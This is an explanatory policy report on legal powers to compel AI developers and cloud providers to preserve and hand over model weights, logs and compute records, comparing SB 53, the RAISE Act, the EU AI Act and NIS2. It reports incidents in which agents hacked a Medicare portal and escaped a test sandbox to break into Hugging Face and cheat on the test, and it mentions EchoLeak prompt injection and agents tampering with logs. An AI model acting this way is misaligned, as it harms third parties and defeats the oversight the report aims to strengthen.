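# Legal powers to compel rapid access to AI model weights, logs and compute records

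## What evidence is at stake, and what does it mean to compel it?

When an AI system causes serious harm, or someone claims it has, private companies hold most of the evidence. The developer has the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model together with the code that runs them. It usually also has the logs, which are records of what a model, its tools and its operators did. The cloud provider that rents out the computing capacity has compute records, which list the chips used, the jobs they ran, when, for whom and at what cost. Public authorities in the European Union and the United States have various legal powers to make these companies hand over this material or open it to examination. These powers differ in whom they bind, what they cover and how quickly they work.

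Suppose a government announces that an AI agent, a system that pursues a task on its own by using software tools, has broken into the national benefits system. Ministers say the attack is continuing and want exceptional powers tonight, including the power to shut down data centres. A judge or a parliamentary committee first has to check whether anyone broke in, whether it was an AI agent and whose, whether a person ordered the attack or the agent started it without instruction, and whether it is still going on.

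Australia had a milder version of this in 2026. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, OpenAI notified Services Australia, the responsible agency, by email on 10 September. The agency's staff then tested the portal and confirmed that it had a vulnerability, but they learned from OpenAI that its agent had exploited the flaw.

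### What each kind of evidence can prove

With a model's weights or a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), an investigator can rerun the model under the conditions of the incident and see whether it does the same thing. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a faithful rerun also requires the exact model version, the same runtime environment, and settings such as the random seed, which fixes the element of chance in a model's output. Even a perfect rerun shows only what the model can do and tends to do. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so they contain no record of what a particular copy did. Investigators may also be unable to get an intact copy. When the evaluation group METR examined the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, in July 2026, it could not query the main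 model involved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's explanation was that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers too.

The system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The agent software, which engineers call scaffolding, is the code that passes text between the user, the model and the tools. Either can show that a company's own choice led to the model's behaviour. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. Investigators also need the transcript to see how the model responded to the prompt. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365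 Copilot that allowed a malicious email to make the assistant reveal confidential data. They could tell from the public notices that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not how or why. They argue that investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the change history of Microsoft's defences to find out.

Transcripts and tool-call logs come closest to a direct record of the event. A full transcript contains the user's request, whatever the agent read, its written reasoning, each command it sent to a tool and each reply. With it the committee could distinguish three explanations that look identical to the victim: a person ordered the attack, the instruction came from a hostile web page, or the agent turned to hacking as a means to some harmless goal. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, adds the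 tools' authentication tokens to the records to keep, since a token ties an action to an account. The paper also points out that an agent can faithfully carry out dangerous instructions from a trusted, authenticated user, so a valid login does not settle who is to blame. Ezell and colleagues caution that an agent's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Logs can also have gaps, or an agent may have tampered with them.

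Network records show which address contacted which machine, when, and often what it sent. They are good evidence that an intrusion happened and of what the intruder touched, but poor evidence of who or what the intruder was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events, from which the company's staff reconstructed the timeline and concluded that an autonomous agent system was at work. The company still did not know which model powered the agents, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anybody can download. This matters for the government's claim because the evidence ministers can produce tonight is the benefits system's own network records. Those records come from the party that wants the powers, and they are weakest on whose agent attacked.

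Job and billing records can connect an attack to a customer account, a data centre and a span of hours. If an account's jobs stopped at nine and the attack went on until midnight, the investigator has a reason to look elsewhere. But the records don't show what a job did, so one that attacks a ministry can look much like one that summarises invoices. Agents also need little computing power compared with training, which makes a single agent hard to pick out from total usage.

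Staff messages can show when a company's engineers first noticed a problem, what they told their managers and whether anyone decided to wait, though they rarely explain why a model acted as it did. Government officials' messages can provide similar evidence. According to Information Age, officials' emails and texts revealed that the Australian Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI's notification.

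### Who holds the evidence, and how it disappears

| Evidence | Usual holders | Common ways to lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Developer; a cloud provider may store an encrypted copy | Further training; deletion of old checkpoints to free storage |
| System prompts and agent software | Developer, or the business that built an agent on the developer's model | Edits without a change history |
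| Transcripts and tool-call logs | Developer; the business running the agent; an outside evaluator, for its own tests | Deletion schedules; resets of the agent's working environment |
| Network records | Victim; cloud provider; services the agent passed through | Overwriting as storage fills; rebuilding of infected machines |
| Job and billing records | Cloud provider, or a developer with its own data centres | Expiry of detailed job data, while invoices tend to last |
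| Staff messages | Developer, cloud provider, victim, government | Automatic deletion in chat applications; use of private phones |

Outside evaluators may also hold evidence. METR's security rules (2026) list material it may handle, including the outputs of unreleased models, reasoning that developers hide from ordinary users, and information about internal incidents. An authority that cannot get an answer from a developer might get part of it from an evaluator, although an evaluator has records only of the tests it ran or the files it received. A company whose only involvement was that the agent used its service can hold evidence too. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later account that its team recovered about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated space for running programs. Users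 also hold evidence, such as the permissions and accounts they gave an agent.

Routine deletion is the most predictable threat to this evidence. OpenAI keeps the abuse-monitoring logs of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, for up to 30 days by default, and these logs may include prompts and responses. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same limit for API inputs and outputs. Both companies keep data longer where the law requires it or where they need it to enforce their own rules. The Medicare incident shows that 30 days can be too short. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, and could do so because the agent was OpenAI's own and the team could review old runs. If a customer's agent had done the same thing through the API and nothing had flagged it at the time, the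 default schedule would have deleted the logs about three weeks before 12 August.

Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not store these customers' prompts or responses after returning the answer. An order served on the developer the next morning would therefore recover neither, and any surviving copies would be with the customer. Anthropic has closed this gap for its most capable systems. Since 9 June 2026 it has applied a retention policy to what it calls Mythos-class models, and it requires organisations with zero data retention to turn on storage in each workspace where they want to use these models. OpenAI still offers zero data retention. The exception, set out in *Our commitment to Zero Data Retention*, is for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company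 has a legal duty to report.

Customers can also lawfully erase records themselves. Under Anthropic's *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, saving a shorter retention period immediately schedules all older data for permanent deletion. A daily process then removes the data, and nobody can recover it. A customer who is a suspect may therefore be able to erase evidence by changing this setting, except for content that Anthropic's safety systems have flagged or that the law requires Anthropic to keep.

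Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs for an initial period and keep them longer if an investigation needs them. They recommend a longer initial period for agents that handle money or users' accounts, but acknowledge that storing logs reduces privacy. A transcript that would show whether an agent was at fault may also contain a patient's history or a company's plans, which is why customers ask for zero retention.

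### The legal instruments, from weakest to strongest

"Compelling" evidence covers several different acts. The instruments below are ordered roughly from most to least dependent on the holder's goodwill. Their names and details vary between countries.

- Voluntary disclosure: the holder offers material on its own terms. METR's six days on OpenAI's premises after the Hugging Face break-in were of this kind. OpenAI defined the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information. METR found the company very forthcoming, but had no right to anything more.
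- Reporting duty: the law obliges a company to tell an authority that an incident happened, before anyone asks. The EU's AI Act places this duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk. The authority receives the company's account of events, which may come without the underlying records.
- Information request: an authority demands documents or answers. Some requests are letters that a company may decline. Others bind, such as the American civil investigative demand, which an agency enforces through a court. In either case the company searches its own files.
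- Preservation order: the holder must keep records unaltered until a later order decides who may see them.
- Access order: the holder must let the authority use or examine a model or system itself.
- On-site inspection: officials enter the premises, look at systems and question staff there.
- Search warrant: a judge authorises officers to enter, search and seize, with or without the company's cooperation and usually without warning.

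A preservation order requires the holder to keep records without disclosing them to the authority. Because it reveals no trade secrets or private messages, a judge can grant it on weaker grounds than a seizure, which makes it useful when time is short. It stops scheduled deletion while the parties argue about access, but it doesn't help with records that are already gone or that the holder never made.

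The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides a recent European example of the access order. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A Commission decision demanding access to a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products, must specify the technical means and the time limit. Access may extend to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would let the provider watch the examination. The regulation sets no fixed number of hours; the provider must comply "without undue delay" and within the limit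 in the decision. The list of possible forms of access is open-ended, but those it names are ways of examining a model as it now runs. It does not name transcripts or billing records, which are evidence of what a model has already done.

Officers with a warrant can seize a disk that they cannot decrypt, while a willing engineer can find the right transcript in minutes, so greater force does not guarantee better information. Force matters most when the holder has a reason to delay or the public has good reason to doubt the holder's account.

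### The five steps of access time

Access time is the time from an incident to when an authority can examine usable evidence. Its stages are detection, notice to an authority, issue of an order, delivery, and a usable result.

Detection lasts from the event until someone recognises it as an incident. In the Medicare case this took up to 54 days. Notice then lasts until an authority that can act learns of the incident. OpenAI's email came at least 29 days after its team documented the breach, then lay unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Issue is the time the authority needs to establish its legal basis, identify the right company, draft the order, obtain any approval and serve it. Delivery ends when the holder hands over the material or opens the system. The usable result comes later, when investigators understand the material well enough to answer the question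 put to them. The transcripts METR received, for example, had no timestamps for individual actions, so its staff had to devise a way to reconstruct the times.

Legislators who want faster access usually set a deadline, which normally governs only one step. In the following example, which uses invented figures, an AI agent attacks a tax office and the steps follow one another without overlap. The law first gives the developer 72 hours to deliver its logs, and Parliament then cuts this to six. The last column assumes that the developer meets the new deadline by sending everything unsorted, which adds two days to the investigators' work.

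| Step | 72-hour deadline | 6-hour deadline | 6-hour deadline, unsorted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 hours | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| Notice to an authority | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Issue of an order | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Delivery | 72 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Usable result | 96 hours | 96 hours | 144 hours |
| Access time | 300 hours | 234 hours | 282 hours |

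The new deadline is one-twelfth as long, but access time falls by only 22 per cent, from twelve and a half days to just under ten. With unsorted data, the reduction is only 18 hours. The Medicare dates show a similar result for a notification deadline. A duty to report within 24 hours of the internal record of 12 August would have brought the notification forward by four weeks, but Services Australia would still have been notified nearly eight weeks after the break-in.

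## How soon must a developer report an incident, and what must it hand over?

A company that develops highly capable AI models may have to report incidents under several laws at once. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a code of practice under the EU's AI Act sets its own deadlines. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's. In California, New York and the EU, the reporting period begins when the developer learns of an event that meets the applicable definition of an incident.

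### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties fall only on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), any one of four events is a "critical safety incident":

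- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

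A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

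Every limb except the deception limb therefore requires actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it to California under the weights limb until someone died or was injured as a result. The bill's whistleblower chapter has a wider version of the weights limb that also covers property damage, but that version doesn't apply to the reporting duty.

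A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The bill gives law enforcement and public safety agencies with jurisdiction as examples, so the first notice may go to a police force rather than to Cal OES.

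The 24-hour duty covers only events that already meet the definition. Suppose an escaped agent is disrupting a hospital's systems but no patient has yet come to harm. The weights and loss-of-control limbs don't apply because they require death or injury, and the damage is far below the catastrophic threshold. The developer would have to report within 24 hours only if the agent had also deceived it in the way the fourth limb describes. In most other cases, the duty begins only once someone has died or been injured and others are still in danger.

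The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the online portal where developers and members of the public file reports. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

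Large frontier developers also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They do this every three months, unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. An investigator could learn from these summaries what a company believed about its internal agents before an incident, but the summaries contain the company's conclusions, not the test results or transcripts behind them.

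A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

### What Cal OES can do with a report

Cal OES must review the reports that developers file and may review those from the public. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year.

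SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand logs or weights, require a developer to answer questions, enter its premises, interview its staff or order it to keep records. The only retention duty in the reporting and transparency chapter requires a developer that publishes a redacted document to keep the unredacted version for five years. That duty does not cover transcripts or tool-call logs. If a report is short and vague, Cal OES can ask for more, but the developer can lawfully decline.

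A California Assembly committee analysed an earlier draft of the bill that had the attorney general administer the reporting system. Reports would have gone directly to an office with subpoena powers under general law. Under the enacted version, they go first to Cal OES, which may take minutes or weeks to pass them on because the bill sets no deadline.

SB 53 also lets Cal OES designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's. A developer can then meet its state duty by declaring that it intends to follow the federal rule and following it, even if that rule doesn't require any report to California. The state could then learn of an incident only if a federal agency chose to share it.

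### Why the law did not cover the Hugging Face hack

California took the view that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico account of the same position and notes that OpenAI itself revealed the break-in.

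According to OpenAI's preliminary account of 21 July, summarised in Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the company was internally testing several models' hacking abilities in an environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability in a server that supplied software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then combined further vulnerabilities with login credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat in the test.

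The provision on model weights doesn't apply because nobody has reported a death or injury from the break-in. Without one, it wouldn't apply even if the intruders had copied a frontier model's weights. The loss-of-control provision also requires a death or injury, so it doesn't apply either, even though OpenAI arguably lost control of its models when they left an environment meant to contain them.

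The catastrophe limb covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, but only if the conduct leads to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. No account of the hack comes near either figure. A lawyer could argue that a smaller harm also results from a catastrophic risk that has partly materialised, but the more natural reading is that the risk materialises when the large loss occurs.

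SB 53's deception provision comes closest to covering the OpenAI incident because it requires no injury, but three parts of it are open to dispute. First, exploiting a flaw in a server doesn't necessarily deceive anyone, so it may not count as a "deceptive technique", which the bill doesn't define. Second, the provision excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. Third, the behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first. A company that decides on any of these grounds that the incident isn't reportable files nothing, and Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to examine the records and check.

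The Medicare breach would probably fall outside the definition too, since nobody has reported an injury from it. The part of the definition on deception covers only techniques that a model uses against its own developer, so deceiving or hacking a third party doesn't meet it.

### OpenAI's request for amendments

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI laboratory to do so. OpenAI proposed two changes in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. One would require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The other would strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models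 from circumventing internal controls.

The first proposal describes the Hugging Face hack almost exactly. It would drop the requirement of death or injury and cover conduct that "could" compromise confidential data, so a near miss would count. But as worded, it would only require developers to monitor for such conduct. The statement doesn't propose a new definition of critical safety incident, a shorter deadline or any state access to logs. Unless legislators also changed the reporting clause, a developer could detect such a break-in and not tell the state.

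The phrase "under training or evaluation" also leaves a gap. If the agent in the Medicare case was in ordinary internal use, the monitoring duty would not have applied to it.

Accounts differ on how far OpenAI has changed its position. Engadget calls the request a "180", while Diario TI notes that in its August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones and did not mention SB 53. Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, blames the gap on the governor's earlier veto of his broader bill, SB 1047.

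### New York's RAISE Act

New York copied California's definition but changed the reporting deadline. Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that replaced most of it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

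New York defines "critical safety incident" by the same four categories as California, so the Hugging Face hack would probably have fallen outside its law too. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes these terms as a concession that legislators won from the governor, who had proposed, like California, to allow 15 days and require a report only once an incident had definitely taken place.

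New York's second trigger makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal inquiry. Under California's SB 53, a company can argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident while its lawyers are still deciding whether a model's behaviour was deceptive. In New York, the 72 hours begin once the facts would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and a court can later work out from the company's messages when that was. In both states, a developer must report imminent danger to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

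Developers send reports to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The reports contain the same four items as in California. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that follows an equivalent federal rule instead must send the New York office a copy of each report at the same time as it files with the federal authorities, which closes the gap in California's version.

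The office has no express power to demand logs or weights either, though two provisions would help it get more than California can. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement that names three contacts, and the main contact is responsible for receiving the office's inquiries. Officials therefore don't have to search for the right person, although the Act doesn't oblige the contact to answer. The office may also make rules, and the Act specifically allows it to consider additional reporting requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information". Such a rule could require a second, fuller report or a list of the records the developer holds, but it would save time only if the office adopted it before an incident.

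New York's original Act would have let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final, negotiated version moved oversight to the new office. It requires developers to keep the unredacted text but does not give the office an express right to read it.

### The EU code of practice

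Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days for these providers, but the Safety and Security chapter of the Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) does. The code is voluntary, but providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, while Meta declined.

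The deadline depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The time runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved, and it is enough to suspect that a causal link is reasonably likely. Infrastructure disruptions and cybersecurity breaches have shorter deadlines than deaths, possibly because they can spread while the developer investigates.

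A break-in at another company would fit the five-day category even if no one was hurt, because the code counts cyberattacks and the theft of weights as cybersecurity breaches. But the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks, so a developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that an intrusion counts only if it seriously harmed property, infrastructure or people's rights. The Act's duties also apply to companies that place models on the EU market, so they may not cover one of the models in the Hugging Face hack, a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

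The first report under the code must contain much more than an American one. It covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the response so far, and a description of the available material on the model's role. An authority can use that description to draft a precise order for the evidence. The signatory then updates the report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolution. The final report adds an analysis of root causes, including the model's outputs and the inputs that contributed to them. Unlike Cal OES, the AI Office can follow up with binding demands, which the next section examines.

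### How the deadlines compare

Cybersecurity laws are a useful comparison because legislators have had longer to work out how quickly a company can report an intrusion. The EU's NIS2 Directive (2022) covers operators in important sectors, including cloud and data centre providers. It works through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 17 October 2024, but many missed that date. China's Administrative Measures for National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting, in force since 1 November 2025, set deadlines in hours for anyone who operates a network in China.

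| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required content | Power to ask for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Cal OES; for the 24-hour duty, an appropriate authority | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement, whether internal use | None in the law |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | Determination of, or reasonable belief in, a critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour duty, an appropriate authority | Same four items | No express power over logs or weights; may add reporting rules |
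| EU code under Article 55 | Awareness of the model's involvement in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Harm, chain of events, model, response, description of available material; root causes later | Yes, under the AI Act |
| NIS2 (EU) | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, one month after that for a final report | National incident response team or regulator | Suspected cause first; then severity, impact and technical signs of intrusion | Yes: data, documents and inspections |
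| China's reporting measures | A "relatively major" or worse network incident | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace authority | Systems affected, time, type and impact first; then causes, leads on the attacker and protection of the scene | Yes, under other laws |

The American AI laws allow more time to report than NIS2 does. A cloud provider under NIS2 must send its first warning 14 days before SB 53's ordinary deadline. NIS2 also covers incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption or considerable damage to others, so a company must report some events that have not yet harmed anyone. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover such events only in the part of their incident definitions that deals with deception.

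California may cut its reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Governor Newsom recommended this on 18 November 2026, along with widening the range of reportable incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Legislators return on 7 December. California bills usually take effect the following January, so a change within six to twelve months would need a two-thirds vote or another special route, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

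### Fast reports or accurate ones

In its findings, the California legislature called timely reporting essential so that authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". SB 53's 15-day deadline is too long for an ongoing risk, because other potential victims stay unwarned and an agent can attack many more systems in that time. Evidence can also be lost before a late notice arrives. Suppose a developer deletes its API logs after 30 days and discovers an incident on day 20. Under SB 53 it can wait until day 35 to report, five days after the logs are deleted. A 48-hour deadline would bring the notice on day 22, leaving eight days to secure them. A careful company would suspend deletion once it knew of the incident, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

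The objection to a short deadline is that a company knows little in the first hours. Hugging Face, for example, could not name the model behind the attack when it disclosed the break-in. A developer that must report at that stage may send an empty form or name the wrong cause, and its engineers may have to answer an official's questions when they could be stopping the attack. A low reporting threshold also produces false alarms, which a small office has to sort from the real cases. An early mistake is especially dangerous when a government wants emergency powers, since ministers could cite a developer's tentative "our agent may be involved" as confirmation of their case for those powers.

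Fear of punishment for honest mistakes is a weaker reason to delay reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption should cover a report in which the developer states plainly what it doesn't yet know.

Staged reporting resolves most of the objection by requiring less at the start. Under NIS2, the 24-hour warning has to cover little more than whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. The company must submit an assessment within 72 hours and report the causes a month later. China's measures similarly let an operator report the basic facts first if it can't yet establish the cause. The first report may still be unreliable under either approach, but the authority knows that it is provisional and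 when to expect a better one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow an amended report but don't require one, so a developer can send a thin statement on the last permitted day and never add to it. If California adopted the 48-hour deadline without a compulsory second report, it would probably receive statements sooner but with less information in them.

In the benefits-system emergency, even a prompt and accurate notice would give the judge only the developer's account, and she would still need the transcript to check it. The transcript could be easier to obtain if the first notice had to list the relevant logs, who holds them and when they are due for deletion, and if filing it automatically suspended the deletion. The EU code requires a description of the available material, and signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. China's measures require the operator to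 report what it has done to protect the scene. Neither American law requires any of this, so a California or New York official who wants the underlying records needs a power to demand them under another law.

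## What can the EU AI Office demand from a model developer?

Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the EU AI Act let the European Commission demand information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model (usually its developer), examine the model, require corrective measures and impose fines. The Act treats the Commission and its AI Office as the same body. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and the Office first used them later that month. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 law amending the Act, left the four articles unchanged. Its new investigative powers concern AI systems, meaning the products and agents that companies build on models.

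Under *Article 88*, only the Commission enforces the rules for these models, so national authorities can't use the powers over them. A market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks products against EU rules, may ask the Commission to act, but the article gives no such right to a court or a parliament. If the benefits system in the opening example belonged to a member state, the judge checking the ministers' claim would need a regulator to make the request and the Commission to agree to it.

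### Requests for information

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, allows the Commission to request the documentation a provider must already draw up under the Act, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. The provider must reply. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

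The Commission doesn't have to consult anyone before sending a request, and Article 91 sets no minimum time for the answer. The AI Office may first hold a discussion with the provider, called a "structured dialogue", but it doesn't have to. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the Office, can also ask the Commission to request information for the panel's own work, but it must substantiate the need.

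"Any additional information" is broad enough to include transcripts, tool-call logs and staff messages, but the Commission must need the material to assess compliance. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, and its logs can show whether it did. A request made only to find out who attacked the benefits system would be easier to challenge, because it would not concern the provider's compliance. A careful official would instead request the same transcripts to check whether the provider had reported the incident fully and on time.

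Article 91 applies only to the provider of the model, not to a separate business that built the agent or a cloud provider that ran it. It also doesn't provide for preservation orders. A provider hasn't breached Article 91 if its normal schedule deletes logs the day before the Commission requests them, though it risks a fine for an incomplete answer if it deletes them after the request.

### Two routes to an evaluation

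The Act calls an examination of the model itself an "evaluation". The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to conduct one on two grounds. The Office may check a provider's compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at Union level, but only in models that the Act classes as having systemic risk. The article mentions a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel, as a typical reason for a systemic-risk investigation, but the words "in particular" mean that the Office can start one without an alert.

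| Step | To check compliance | To investigate systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information request with an insufficient result | Compulsory | Not needed |
| Qualified alert from the scientific panel | Not needed | Optional |
| Consulting the European AI Board | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Structured dialogue with the provider | Optional | Optional |
| Appointing outside experts | Optional | Optional |
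| Access decision with reasons, deadline and warning of fines, if the Office needs access | Compulsory | Compulsory |

A systemic-risk investigation is the better choice in an emergency because the Commission can skip a round of questions and answers. The Commission still has to know whose model to examine, and Hugging Face could not have provided that information when it disclosed its break-in.

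The Board consists of representatives of the member states. Under Article 92, the Office must consult the Board but doesn't need its agreement, and the article sets no minimum time for the consultation. If the Board had already agreed on an emergency procedure, members could probably give their views within hours. Without one, the consultation is the compulsory step most likely to delay an urgent evaluation.

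Skipping the structured dialogue saves time, but the Office gives up a chance to ask about the provider's internal tests, safeguards and procedures before drafting its decision. A short call with the engineers might reveal, for instance, that the model's logs are on a different system from its weights, or that only one old checkpoint matches the version involved. An official who does not know this may demand the wrong thing and have to start again.

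### What access can include

Article 2 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 allows several forms of access, provided that they suit the aims of the evaluation. Through an API, examiners can send the model tasks and read its answers, much as a customer would. Internal access could let them use versions or settings that customers never see. With the weights and source code, they could run the model under controlled conditions, and with access to the hosting infrastructure, they could check how the provider deployed it.

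The regulation also lists access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", but does not define system state. The term plausibly includes the instructions and memory that an agent carries from one step to the next. If so, an examiner could pause a rerun of the attack, remove a suspicious instruction that the agent had read on a web page, and let the agent continue. If the agent then stopped attacking, the web page would be a likely cause.

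The Commission can demand more access than a developer gives its own employees, because the regulation states that access may include all levels granted to employees but "is not limited to" them. OpenAI had closed the main model in the Hugging Face break-in to its own researchers as well as to METR. A company in that position could not satisfy a Commission decision by pointing out that its staff have no access either. Providers must also ensure that technical or other constraints don't materially impede an appropriate evaluation, which would give the Commission grounds to ask for a deactivated model to be switched back on. The decision can set minimum levels of performance, latency and throughput, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow to use.

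The incident's transcripts are still easier to obtain under Article 91. Employee-level access arguably includes the company's log store, since staff can usually search it, but the provider could answer that old logs are not an element of the model. The AI Office could avoid this dispute by serving an information request and an access decision together.

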